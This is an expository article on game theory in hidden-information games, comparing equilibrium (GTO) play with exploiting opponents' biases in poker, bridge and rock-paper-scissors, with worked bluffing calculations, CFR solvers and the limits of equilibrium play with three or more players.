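# Opponent modelling and bluffing: exploiting biases versus equilibrium play in poker, bridge and similar games

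## Hidden cards, mixed strategies and what a bias is

Opponent modelling means estimating how a particular opponent chooses actions and adjusting one's own play to suit. It matters most in games with hidden information, such as poker and bridge, where players see only some of the cards and have to infer the rest from other players' actions. A poker player who notices that an opponent gives up too easily can bluff that opponent more often. Alternatively, a player can ignore the opponent's habits and play an equilibrium strategy, which poker players call "game theory optimal" or GTO. Such a strategy randomises among actions in a fixed way, and no opponent can push its average result below a guaranteed level.

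In a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, equilibrium play does not lose to an opponent with strong habits, contrary to a common claim. But it can earn much less than a strategy built around those habits, so the question is when the extra profit justifies the risk of pursuing it.

### Why a predictable player loses

In a game of perfect information, such as chess, every player knows everything that has happened so far. In a game of imperfect information, players have to act without knowing something that matters, like the opponent's cards in poker or the opponent's simultaneous choice in rock-paper-scissors.

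This changes how much secrecy matters. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) lists Connect Four and checkers among the perfect-information games that researchers have solved. A player with the solution to Connect Four could show it to the opponent before the first move without losing any advantage, because the moves are right whatever the opponent knows.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows why this fails when information is hidden. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and one a 20% chance of death from cobras. An armed pursuer waits on the far side and will shoot the fugitive if they have both picked the same bridge. The safe bridge looks best, so the pursuer will expect the fugitive there. That seems a reason to risk the rocks,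 but the pursuer can follow that reasoning too, which seems a reason to risk the cobras, and so on. The pursuer can work through any argument that singles out one bridge.

The fugitive's way out is to choose at random. Even if the pursuer knows the odds, she can't know how the dice will land.

### The basic terms, in rock-paper-scissors

A strategy is a plan for every situation the player might face. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The uniform strategy gives every available action the same probability.

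Suppose the winner of each round of rock-paper-scissors takes 1 chip from the loser and a tie pays nothing. This is a zero-sum game, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose also that an opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The expected payoff of a choice is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For paper, that is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 chips per round.

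| Own strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against the 50/25/25 opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Always scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Uniform strategy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform, with 10 percentage points moved from scissors to paper | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Always playing paper is the best response to this opponent, meaning the strategy that earns the most against the opponent's strategy. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always playing paper loses every round.

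The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a Nash equilibrium as a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players using the uniform strategy. The table shows why this is an equilibrium. The uniform row is zero in every column, so the uniform player averages zero whatever the opponent does. That guaranteed average is the value of the game. The drawback is that the uniform player gains nothing on average even against an opponent who plays rock half the time.

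A strategy's exploitability is how far its expected payoff falls below the value of the game when the opponent plays a best response. Constant paper has an exploitability of 1 chip per round, and the uniform strategy has an exploitability of 0. The 50/25/25 opponent has an exploitability of 0.25, which is also what constant paper wins against it, because one side's shortfall in a two-player zero-sum game is the other side's gain. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) states that equilibrium play against a fixed opponent who is out of equilibrium forfeits up to the full gain that a best response would bring.

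### Three meanings of "uniform"

In discussions of equilibrium play, "uniform" can mean choosing all actions equally often, using one fixed mix of actions against everyone, or assuming that the opponent chooses all actions equally often. Arguments often go wrong by taking a claim that is true of one meaning and applying it to another.

Choosing each action with equal probability breaks even in rock-paper-scissors because each action beats one other, loses to one other, and wins or loses the same amount. In games without that symmetry, equal probabilities can do worse than equilibrium. If the fugitive picks each bridge a third of the time, a pursuer who always guards the safe bridge limits the chance of survival to about 56.7%. The equilibrium mix takes the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%, and guarantees about a 59.5% chance of survival. The fugitive should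 use the safest bridge least because the pursuer gains most by guarding it.

A fixed mix is safe to use against everyone if it is an equilibrium strategy, because its average result then never falls below the value of the game. In most games, an equilibrium mix doesn't give the actions equal probabilities. Other fixed mixes can be exploited. A player who used the 50/25/25 mix against everyone would lose an average of 0.25 chips per round to anyone who worked it out.

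Assuming that an opponent chooses all actions equally often is an opponent model, and usually a bad one. In rock-paper-scissors, it makes every reply look equally good, so a player who believed it would see no reason to favour paper against someone who plays rock too often. In poker, it would mean treating a large bet as no evidence of a strong hand. Equilibrium play doesn't require this assumption, because its guarantee holds however the opponent plays.

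### Poker

Poker players compete for a pot of chips. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2007) describes the few actions available to them. A player who bets adds chips to the pot, and the others must match the bet to stay in the hand. Facing a bet, a player can call (match it), raise (match it and add more) or fold (give up the hand and any claim on the pot). When there is nothing to match, a player can check, which means declining to bet. If everyone but one player folds, that player takes the pot without showing any cards. Otherwise the hand ends in a showdown, where the remaining players reveal their cards and the strongest hand wins.

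A bluff is a bet with a weak hand, made in the hope that a better hand will fold. Since a successful bluff ends the hand before the showdown, the opponent normally doesn't find out it was a bluff. This makes poker opponents much harder to study than rock-paper-scissors opponents, whose every choice is visible.

Most of the research concerns Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards then appear face up in stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and another after each one. "Heads-up" means that only two people are playing. In limit hold'em the bet sizes are fixed, while in no-limit a player may bet anything up to all of their chips. Before the deal, two players put in forced bets called blinds, the larger of which is the big blind. The standard measure of a win rate is the number of big blinds won per 100 hands.

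The value of a poker game to one seat need not be zero. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, solved a version with three cards, in which each player gets one card and only one bet is possible. With best play on both sides, the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of the opening stake per hand, which Kuhn attributed to having to take the initiative. In the solution, the second player bluffs with the lowest card one time in three after the first player passes, although that card can never win a showdown. The equilibrium strategy keeps the first player's average loss small but can't guarantee breaking even. If the players alternate seats, the game's overall value to each is zero.

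A poker player who mixes actions equally can lose heavily. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) calculates how much some simple strategies could lose at heads-up limit hold'em. A player who ignores the cards, never folds, and splits evenly between calling and raising can lose about 241 big blinds per 100 hands. Folding every hand loses only 75. For scale, the same paper gives 5 big blinds per 100 hands as a strong professional's target.

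The size of a win matters in poker, though it often doesn't in chess. Johanson points out that a player who wins a little from every opponent can finish behind one who loses a little to half of them and wins a lot from the rest. This has happened in a tournament for poker programs.

### Bridge

Bridge is a game for four people in two partnerships, with partners sitting opposite each other. Each player holds 13 cards. The game begins with an auction, in which players bid by naming a number of tricks and a trump suit, or no trumps. The highest bid becomes the contract, and the side that made it must take at least that many tricks. One member of that side, the declarer, plays both hands, and the other lays their cards face up on the table as the dummy. The other two players are the defenders.

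Each trick consists of one card from each of the four hands. A player must follow suit, which means playing a card of the suit the first player led, if they have one. A player with none may play a trump or throw away a card from another suit. The highest trump wins the trick, or the highest card of the suit led if nobody plays a trump.

Everyone can see the dummy, so the declarer is uncertain only about how the remaining cards are divided between the two defenders. The cards the defenders play are evidence about this, and they also use some of their low cards as coded signals to each other. Bridge players can bluff by making bids that misdescribe their hand or playing cards that suggest a false holding, but unlike a poker bluff, a bridge bluff can fool the bluffer's partner. Defenders often have two or more cards that would do equally well, and they tend to have habits in how they choose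 between them.

### Frequencies and sequences

A bias is a regular departure from equilibrium in how often a player chooses each action, or a pattern in the order of the choices. Detecting each kind requires a different method.

A bias in frequencies shows up in simple counts. Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, gives the example of an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. If those proportions hold, always playing scissors earns 0.35 chips per round. In poker the counts have to be specific to the situation, since folding often with weak hands is not a mistake. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, built biased opponents for Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with a six-card deck. They started from an equilibrium strategy and, wherever it mixed between actions, shifted the probabilities in one direction.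 Among the more strongly biased opponents, exploitability was 53 big blinds per 100 hands for the one who called too much, 48 for the one who folded too much and 126 for the one who raised too much.

Counting how often an opponent makes each choice does not reveal a bias in the order of those choices. Ganzfried's example is an opponent who repeats the cycle rock, paper, scissors. Someone who spots the cycle wins every round, even though each choice comes up a third of the time, just as in equilibrium. Milder patterns can also be exploited. An opponent who never makes the same choice twice running, but picks evenly between the other two, also plays each choice a third of the time overall. After rock, the next choice must be paper or scissors, so scissors wins half the time and ties the other half, for an average of 0.5 chips per round. That is twice what the 50/25/25 opponent gives away.

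*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) divides the exploitation of a biased opponent into predicting their next action and finding the best response to it. The second task is easy in rock-paper-scissors, but in poker it can take a great deal of computation, and an error in the prediction carries over into the response.

### Three positions

There are three main views about what to do with all this:

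- Play the equilibrium strategy against everyone, because its guarantee holds whoever the opponent is.
- Play the best response to one's beliefs about the opponent, because real opponents have biases and the equilibrium strategy leaves much of the available profit behind.
- Deviate from equilibrium to use a bias, but only as far as a fixed limit on the worst-case loss allows.

The strategy in the last row of the rock-paper-scissors table is an example of limited deviation. It earns 0.05 chips per round from the biased opponent and can never lose more than 0.1 on average. How strict the limit should be is open to argument. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the strict version, in which the player must still expect at least the value of the game. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) allows a chosen amount of slack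 below a guaranteed starting level, and every strategy the player uses must stay within it.

The gains and losses from exploiting an opponent are much larger in real poker than in the table. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) tested programs at heads-up limit hold'em against a very weak opponent called A60. A near-equilibrium program beat it by 9.3 big blinds per 100 hands, so equilibrium play does profit from some mistakes in poker. A program tailored to A60 beat it by 217. The tailored program then lost to all seven other programs it faced. Its worst loss was 70 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly as much as it would have lost by folding every hand.

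## The case for equilibrium play

Any attempt to exploit an opponent carries some of the risk that hurt the program tailored to A60. A player who adjusts to an opponent's mistake becomes exploitable too, as the former poker professional Igor Kurganov explains in Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It*. The alternative is to find the strategy with the best worst-case result and play it against everyone.

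### The minimax theorem

The French mathematician Émile Borel looked for such strategies in the early 1920s. According to Siegfried's *A Beautiful Math* (2006), he showed that they exist in some special cases of two-player zero-sum games but doubted that anyone could prove it for all such games. John von Neumann proved it, presenting the result in Göttingen in December 1926 and publishing it in 1928. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made it the basis of their book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Bowling and colleagues point out that both Borel and von Neumann wanted a mathematical explanation of bluffing in poker.

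*John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes in detail a simplification on which von Neumann's proof depends. A strategy is a complete plan, so a player could in principle choose it before the cards are dealt. This reduces a game with many moves to one choice by each player, made without seeing the other's plan. Averaging over the possible deals removes the luck of the cards and leaves a table of average payoffs, like the one for rock-paper-scissors but much larger.

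Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses mixed strategy x and the second uses mixed strategy y. The minimax theorem states that

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)]

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows x and makes the most damaging reply. The right side is the least the second player can hold the first to, even if the first player knows y. The two sides are equal, and this number is the value of the game.

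A player can announce an equilibrium strategy in advance and lose nothing by it. But its guarantee holds only on average, so the player can still lose during a long run of bad cards.

### Solving a small poker game

The one-bet game is small enough to solve by hand. There are 2 chips in the pot. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to hold a hand that is sure to win at showdown or one that is sure to lose, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can check, which leads straight to a showdown, or bet 1 chip. After a bet, the other player, the caller, can fold or call.

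Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* solves a general version with any pot, any bet and any chance of a winning hand. It gives an example from five-card stud, a form of poker in which most cards lie face up. One player shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the other shows a pair of kings. The first player wins only if their hidden card is a 4 or a 9, which would complete a run of five.

It's easiest to treat the chips already in the pot as belonging to neither player. The bettor's payoffs are then:

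| Bettor's hand | Check | Bet, and the caller folds | Bet, and the caller calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Losing | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The two players' payoffs add up to 2 instead of 0, but this doesn't change the strategies because the total is constant. Ferguson and Ferguson subtract the 1 chip each player put into the pot at the start, so their figures for the bettor are 1 chip lower.

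With a winning hand, betting earns 2 or 3 chips and checking earns 2, so the bettor should always bet. The remaining unknowns are how often the bettor should bluff with a losing hand and how often the opponent should call.

Suppose first that neither player randomises. If the bettor never bluffs, a caller who knows this will always fold, and the bettor will average 1 chip per hand. If the bettor bluffs with every losing hand, the caller will always call, and the average will again be 1. The bettor can therefore guarantee only 1 chip per hand, while the caller can hold the bettor to 1.5 by always calling and does worse by always folding. The minimax theorem implies that mixed strategies close this gap.

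To find the caller's mix, let c be the probability of a call. A bluff wins 2 chips when the caller folds and loses 1 when the caller calls, so its average payoff is

2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c

Checking a losing hand earns 0. If c is below 2/3, bluffing beats checking and the bettor should bluff with every losing hand. If c is above 2/3, the bettor should never bluff. When c is exactly 2/3, bluffing and checking earn the same, so the bettor cannot exploit the caller. The equilibrium caller therefore calls 2/3 of the time.

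The bettor's mix comes from the caller's decision. Let q be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins 3 chips against a bluff (the pot of 2 plus the bettor's chip) and loses 1 chip against a winning hand. Its average payoff is

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

Folding earns 0, so the caller is indifferent between calling and folding when q is 1/4, meaning the bettor bluffs once for every three bets with a winning hand. Since losing hands are as common as winning ones, the bettor should bluff with 1/3 of the losing hands.

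In six typical hands, the bettor has three winning hands and three losing ones. The bettor bets all three winning hands, bluffs with one losing hand and checks the other two. If the caller always folds, the bettor wins 2 chips on each of the four bets, for a total of 8. If the caller always calls, the bettor wins 3 chips on each winning hand and loses 1 on the bluff, which also totals 8. Either way, the bettor earns an average of 4/3 chips per hand.

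The same holds for every calling frequency in between. Each call gains the bettor 1 chip on a winning hand and costs 3 on a bluff, but there are three times as many winning hands as bluffs, so the gains and losses cancel exactly.

| Bettor's strategy | Caller always folds | Caller calls 2/3 of the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 1 | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| Bluffs with every losing hand | 2 | 4/3 | 1 |
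| Equilibrium: bluffs with 1/3 of losing hands | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Bets half of all hands, whatever they are | 3/2 | 7/6 | 1 |

So the caller's bias neither hurts nor helps the equilibrium bettor. Against this bettor, players who call every bet and players who fold to every bet both give up exactly 4/3 chips per hand. A bettor who knew about either habit could earn more.

The last row shows the uniform strategy. Against a caller who always calls, it averages a gain of 2.5 chips with winning hands and a loss of 0.5 with losing hands. Its overall average is 1 chip, which is 1/3 of a chip less than equilibrium guarantees. The uniform bettor errs by checking half of the winning hands and by bluffing so often that half of all bets are bluffs.

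The solution changes with the size of the bet. According to a column in Card Player, a quarter of bets should be bluffs when the bet is half the pot, as here, and a third when the bet equals the pot. The larger bet gives the caller worse odds, so the bettor can bluff more often before calling becomes profitable. At equilibrium, the caller calls with a frequency equal to the pot divided by the pot plus the bet. This frequency doesn't depend on how often the bettor has a winning hand, unless winning hands are very common. In the one-bet game, once three-quarters of hands are winners, the bettor can bet every hand and the caller should always fold.

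### Bluffing as a frequency

Von Neumann thought that bluffing belonged in mathematics, though people usually think of it as psychological and dependent on nerve and on reading the other player. He said that "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". Kuhn solved three-card poker in a paper he opened by noting that psychology "supposedly" put the game beyond mathematical treatment.

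The solution to the one-bet game does not refer to either player's state of mind. Against the equilibrium caller, a bluff earns exactly 0 on average, the same as giving up, but bluffing increases what the winning hands earn. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller can fold to every bet, and the winning hands collect only the pot. Bluffing at the right frequency prevents the caller from limiting the bettor in this way and raises the bettor's guarantee from 1 chip to 4/3.

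Von Neumann's poker model also shows which hands to bluff with. Each player gets a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand, and the higher number wins. The first player can bet or check, and the second can call or fold. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, give the solution for a bet equal to the pot. The first player bets with hands above 7/9, bluffs with hands below 1/9, and checks the rest. The second player calls with hands above 5/9.

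The player bluffs with the worst hands because a called bluff will almost always lose, whichever weak hand is behind it. A middling hand can win a showdown if the player checks, and bluffing with it gives up that chance. In Borel's earlier model, a player who didn't bet had to fold, so a middling hand had no such value and the choice of bluffing hand made no difference to the guarantee.

In von Neumann's equilibrium, which assumes a single bet size, the bettor bluffs with the worst ninth of hands. The bettor doesn't need to randomise further, because the deal is already random. Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that this equilibrium disappears if the bettor can choose among many sizes, and gives another in which the bettor does randomise with weak hands.

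Equilibrium play also allows more than one style in some games. In Kuhn's game, the first player can bluff with the lowest card anywhere from never to a third of the time, as long as they bet the highest card three times as often and adjust how often they call with the middle card to match. All of these strategies guarantee the same average of −1/18.

### Mistakes that cost money against equilibrium

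The *Card Player* column says that someone who follows these ratios can't be exploited but can't exploit anyone else either. That is right about a caller's frequency in the one-bet game but too strong for poker in general, since the near-equilibrium program beat A60.

In the one-bet game, a bettor facing an equilibrium caller loses nothing by bluffing too often or too rarely, since bluffing and checking a losing hand both earn 0. But checking a winning hand earns only 2 chips, where a bet would have averaged 2 2/3. The bettor who bets half of all hands therefore earns 7/6 chips per hand, 1/6 less than at equilibrium, and the caller gains that 1/6 without having noticed anything about the bettor.

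Game theorists call a mistake of this sort a gift, because it lets an equilibrium strategy win more than the value of the game. An obvious gift in Kuhn's three-card poker is for the first player to pass with the lowest card and then call the second player's bet. The call can't win. In one deal out of six, the first player has the lowest card and the second player has the highest, and the call costs a second chip. A first player who always did this would lose an average of 2/9 of the opening stake per hand instead of 1/18.

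Against an equilibrium strategy, an opponent does equally well with any of the actions that their own equilibrium strategy mixes, so they lose nothing by mixing them in the wrong proportions. They usually do lose by choosing an action that equilibrium play would avoid. Real poker has many such mistakes, such as folding a very strong hand or calling with a hand that every possible bluff beats.

An equilibrium player's winnings can also depend on which equilibrium strategy they use. In von Neumann's model, the second player can call with various selections of middling hands and keep the guarantee, provided the overall proportion is right. But if the first player mistakenly bluffs with middling hands, the second player gains most by calling with only the best of the available hands. Ferguson and Ferguson recommend that version because it exploits the error without giving anything up.

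### Computing equilibria for large games

Calculation by hand quickly becomes impractical. Leduc hold'em, the six-card game, has only 288 distinct decision points, but Bowling and colleagues put the number of complete plans without randomisation at over 10^86, far too many to list in a table of every plan against every other.

Most large poker solutions come from counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program plays both sides of the game against itself and adjusts each decision point separately. "Regret" here is a running total for each action: how much more it would have earned than the strategy in use at the time. The method has four steps:

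1. Start with the uniform strategy at every decision point.
2. Work through the game and calculate what each action would have earned against the other side's current strategy. Add the difference from the current strategy's result to that action's regret.
3. Set the next strategy by choosing actions in proportion to their positive regrets. An action with zero or negative regret gets no weight.
4. Repeat many times, and output the average of all the strategies used along the way.

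"Counterfactual" means that, in the second step, the program weights each decision point by how likely the cards and the opponent are to lead there, ignoring the player's own probability of going there. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, this keeps the program learning about situations that its current strategy rarely reaches.

For example, in the first round of the one-bet game, the bettor bluffs with half of the losing hands and the caller calls half the time. A bluff then averages 0.5 chips and a check 0, so betting a losing hand gets positive regret. Calling also gets positive regret, because half of the bets are bluffs. In the second round, the bettor bluffs with every losing hand and the caller calls every bet, so each bluff loses a chip. The total regrets for a losing hand are now 0.25 for betting and 0.75 for checking, so the bettor bluffs a quarter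 of the time in the third round. The strategies keep changing, but their averages approach the solution found above, with 1/3 of losing hands bluffed and 2/3 of bets called.

The players' average strategies approach equilibrium because each player's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) states that, in a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret is at most ε, neither could gain more than 2ε by abandoning their average strategy. The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

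Bowling and colleagues used a faster version called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero after every iteration, so an action that did badly early on can return as soon as it becomes useful. They ran it on 200 computers with 24 processors each to solve heads-up limit hold'em, a game with 3.19 × 10^14 decision points.

Their solution is approximate, but they called the game "essentially" solved once the strategy's exploitability fell below 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands. They justified that threshold by imagining a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That opponent would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

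Commercial programs called solvers now do similar calculations for poker players. Scientific American reports that professionals memorise the recommendations of solvers such as PioSOLVER for common situations and draw general lessons for rarer ones. Liv Boeree, a former professional, told the magazine that anyone who played the best at high stakes without studying solvers would get "eaten alive".

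### When the computed strategy is only approximate

The minimax guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium. Nobody could compute one for heads-up no-limit hold'em when Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested the leading programs in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. The game had over 10^160 decision points, so the programs solved a smaller version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, then translated the result back to the full game.

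Lisý and Bowling built an opponent that had access to each program's strategy. After every action, it calculated the exact probability that the program held each possible hand. It then chose the most profitable reply on the simplifying assumption that nobody would bet again. A perfect opponent would win at least as much, so this opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

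Every competition program tested could lose more than 318 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 75 for folding every hand. This weakness did not show in the tournament results, because the three best programs in the 2016 competition had finished within 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands of each other in their matches.

Much of the weakness came from treating different hands as identical. But a program that distinguished every hand had a different problem, because it could consider very few bet sizes. An opponent limited to those sizes could win at most 9 big blinds per 100 hands from it, while one who used other sizes won 240.

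The programs were in much less danger in practice than these figures suggest, because a human opponent can't look up a program's exact probabilities for every hand. The least exploitable of the competition programs had even lost its match against a more exploitable one. But the test does undermine the claim that such a program can't lose because it plays "the equilibrium".

*Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a newer method, in which the search stops partway through the game and a neural network estimates the value of what remains. This avoids solving the whole game, but the quality of the strategy then depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

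People who learn from solvers add errors of their own, since nobody can memorise every frequency. They may also unknowingly reveal their hands through mannerisms and hesitations, known as "tells", which Ferguson and Ferguson note are left out of the one-bet calculation. A player who bluffs with exactly 1/3 of losing hands but hesitates before each bluff is no longer playing the equilibrium strategy.

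### Three or more players

Von Neumann defined his games for any number of players, but in 1928 he could prove his theorem only for two. The restriction matters because an opponent can't gain by leaving equilibrium against an equilibrium strategy, and in a two-player zero-sum game that means the equilibrium player can't lose by it. With a third player, one opponent's mistake can hurt both that opponent and the equilibrium player, while the third player gains.

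A simple game shows how this happens. Three players each choose heads or tails at the same time. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays each of the others 1 chip. If all three match, nobody pays. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing tails, because anyone who switched alone would lose 2 chips.

If one player follows the heads equilibrium and the other two follow the tails equilibrium, the first player loses 2 chips every round, even though each player has chosen an equilibrium strategy. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

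Randomising doesn't solve the problem. All three players tossing a fair coin is also an equilibrium, and each breaks even on average. But if the other two always choose heads, a player who tosses a coin is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 chip per round. The other two can cause this loss just by sharing a habit, without working together.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the difficulty of choosing among equilibria with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players pick points on a ring and want to be as far from each other as possible. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, however it is rotated around the ring. Players who each pick a position from a different arrangement will probably not end up evenly spaced. Facebook AI acknowledges in its account of the six-player poker program Pluribus that even an exact equilibrium strategy can therefore lose when there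 are more than two players. There is also no known efficient way to compute an equilibrium for such games in general.

The case for equilibrium play is weaker when payoffs aren't zero-sum, even with two players. A couple who want to spend the evening together may have one equilibrium in which both go to the opera and another in which both go to a football match. If each follows a different one, they spend the evening apart. Heads-up poker for money is close to zero-sum, but if a casino takes a fee from each pot, the players' combined result is negative. Two players who follow the equilibrium perfectly and alternate seats will then both lose money.

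## The case for playing to one's beliefs about the opponent

An equilibrium bettor in the one-bet game averages 4/3 chips per hand whatever the caller does, and so gains nothing from knowing the caller's habits. On the Bayesian view, that wastes information. A Bayesian player gives a probability to each thing the opponent might do, uses those probabilities to work out the average payoff of each available strategy, and plays the one with the highest average. If p(s) is the probability that the opponent uses strategy s, and u(r, s) is the payoff from playing r against it, the player chooses r to maximise

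the sum over all s of p(s) × u(r, s)

These probabilities are subjective. They measure one person's confidence about a particular opponent, and someone else could reasonably hold different ones. The idea is almost as old as game theory. In *Assessing Strategic Risk*, Aumann and Dreze (2005) credit an early version to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, which suggested combining the strategic features of the game with "psychological" information about the adversary.

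### Profits and risks in the one-bet game

Let c be the probability that the caller calls a bet, and let b be the share of losing hands with which the bettor bluffs. The bettor always bets a winning hand, which averages 2 + c chips. Since a bluff averages 2 − 3c, a losing hand averages b(2 − 3c), and the bettor's overall average is

[2 + c + b(2 − 3c)] / 2

An opponent who calls only 40% of the time folds too often. Each bluff then earns 0.8 chips on average, so the bettor should bluff with every losing hand. This earns 1.6 chips per hand, a fifth more than the 1.33 from equilibrium play. Against an opponent who calls 90% of the time, a bluff loses 0.7 chips on average, and a bettor who never bluffs earns 1.45 chips per hand.

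The bettor can beat equilibrium even with an inaccurate estimate of how often the opponent calls. Always bluffing earns 2 − c chips, where c is the fraction of bets the opponent calls, so it beats equilibrium whenever the opponent calls less than two-thirds of the time. If the bettor expects a calling rate of 40% and the true rate is 60%, always bluffing still earns 1.4 chips. The bettor does worse than equilibrium by misjudging whether the rate is above or below two-thirds. If the opponent in fact calls every bet, always bluffing earns only 1 chip, a third of a chip less than equilibrium guarantees.

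Suppose the bettor thinks the opponent is either the 40% caller, with probability p, or someone who always calls. Always bluffing then averages

1.6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 0.6p

which is more than 4/3 only when p is above 5/9.

| Bettor's strategy | Against the 40% caller | Against the constant caller | Average if p = 1/2 | Average if p = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffs with every losing hand | 1.6 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.45 |
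| Never bluffs | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.275 |
| Equilibrium | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

When p is below 5/9, the Bayesian never bluffs, which earns an average of 1.5 − 0.3p, again more than the 4/3 from equilibrium play. At 5/9, the overall chance of a call is 2/3 and all three strategies earn the same. A Bayesian bettor whose confidence falls from 56% to 55% therefore switches from bluffing with every losing hand to bluffing with none.

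Close to the threshold, the expected profit is tiny compared with what the bettor could gain or lose. At p = 0.6, always bluffing has an expected profit about 0.03 chips higher than equilibrium play, but the bettor will average either 0.27 more or 0.33 less, depending on the opponent. Someone who trusts the 60% figure should still always bluff, since the expected profit already accounts for the bad case. But if the right figure were 55%, always bluffing would have no expected advantage over equilibrium play.

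### Why a best response seldom mixes

The formula for the bettor's average multiplies b by 2 − 3c, so bluffing more often raises the average when c is below 2/3 and lowers it when c is above 2/3. The best b is therefore 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If c is exactly 2/3, b doesn't affect the average.

The same reasoning applies to any game. The average payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. A player with a fixed belief can therefore always do as well with a pure strategy (one with no randomising) as with any mix. Mixing does equally well only when two or more actions tie for best.

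This makes a Bayesian player easy to exploit once the opponent notices the pattern. A caller who spots either pure strategy can limit the bettor to 1 chip per hand, but a bettor with a fixed belief about the caller sees no need to guard against this.

A Bayesian has a reason to bluff less when the game will continue. A called bluff reveals how the bettor has been playing, and the caller may call more often later. The bettor therefore needs beliefs about how the caller will react, and the best response becomes a plan for the whole session, which could include giving up some profitable bluffs to keep the caller folding.

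### Ellsberg's reluctant duelist

The economist Daniel Ellsberg was an early critic of the idea that minimax is the only rational rule for two-player zero-sum games. In "Theory of the Reluctant Duelist" (1956), he argued that minimax is often too defensive. He thought it suited someone who is forced into a duel and cares only about losing as little as possible.

Much of Ellsberg's case rests on doubt about the opponent. Zappia (2015) explains in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* that a player who doubts that the other side will follow minimax may have good reason to depart from it. Ellsberg thought that players' uncertainty about what others believe about them was "almost universal".

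The one-bet game shows why this doubt matters. Even a bettor who is certain that the caller will call exactly 2/3 of the time has no reason to prefer bluffing with 1/3 of losing hands, because every bluffing frequency earns 4/3 against that caller. The bettor chooses 1/3 to protect against a caller who would notice any other frequency and adjust. If the caller won't adjust, the bettor gives up profit for protection they don't need.

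Von Neumann and Morgenstern had also given conditions for consistent choice among gambles, from which they derived the rule of maximising expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how much a person prefers an outcome. Hart and colleagues (1994) point out that these conditions don't imply that a player should value a zero-sum game at its minimax value. They set out to add what was missing, and they list Ellsberg among the earlier critics who found the original argument incomplete.

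Ellsberg later cast doubt on the Bayesian alternative too. In a 1961 paper, he described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most of the people he asked didn't care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred to bet on the urn with the known proportion. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both attitudes.

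A poker player facing a stranger has a similar problem, because they may have no specific estimate of how often the stranger calls. Rothe argues that a player who dislikes this sort of uncertainty can rationally play for the best worst case against a non-rational opponent, provided that neither a theory nor an observed regularity narrows down what the opponent will do. This argument for caution therefore applies only when the player knows little about how the opponent will play. A few hundred observed hands could be enough to make it inapplicable.

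### Measuring beliefs about an opponent

Economists usually define subjective probabilities using bets. If someone is indifferent between getting a dollar if it rains tomorrow and having a 40% chance of a dollar, their probability of rain is 40%. Unlike the weather, an opponent might respond to the bet.

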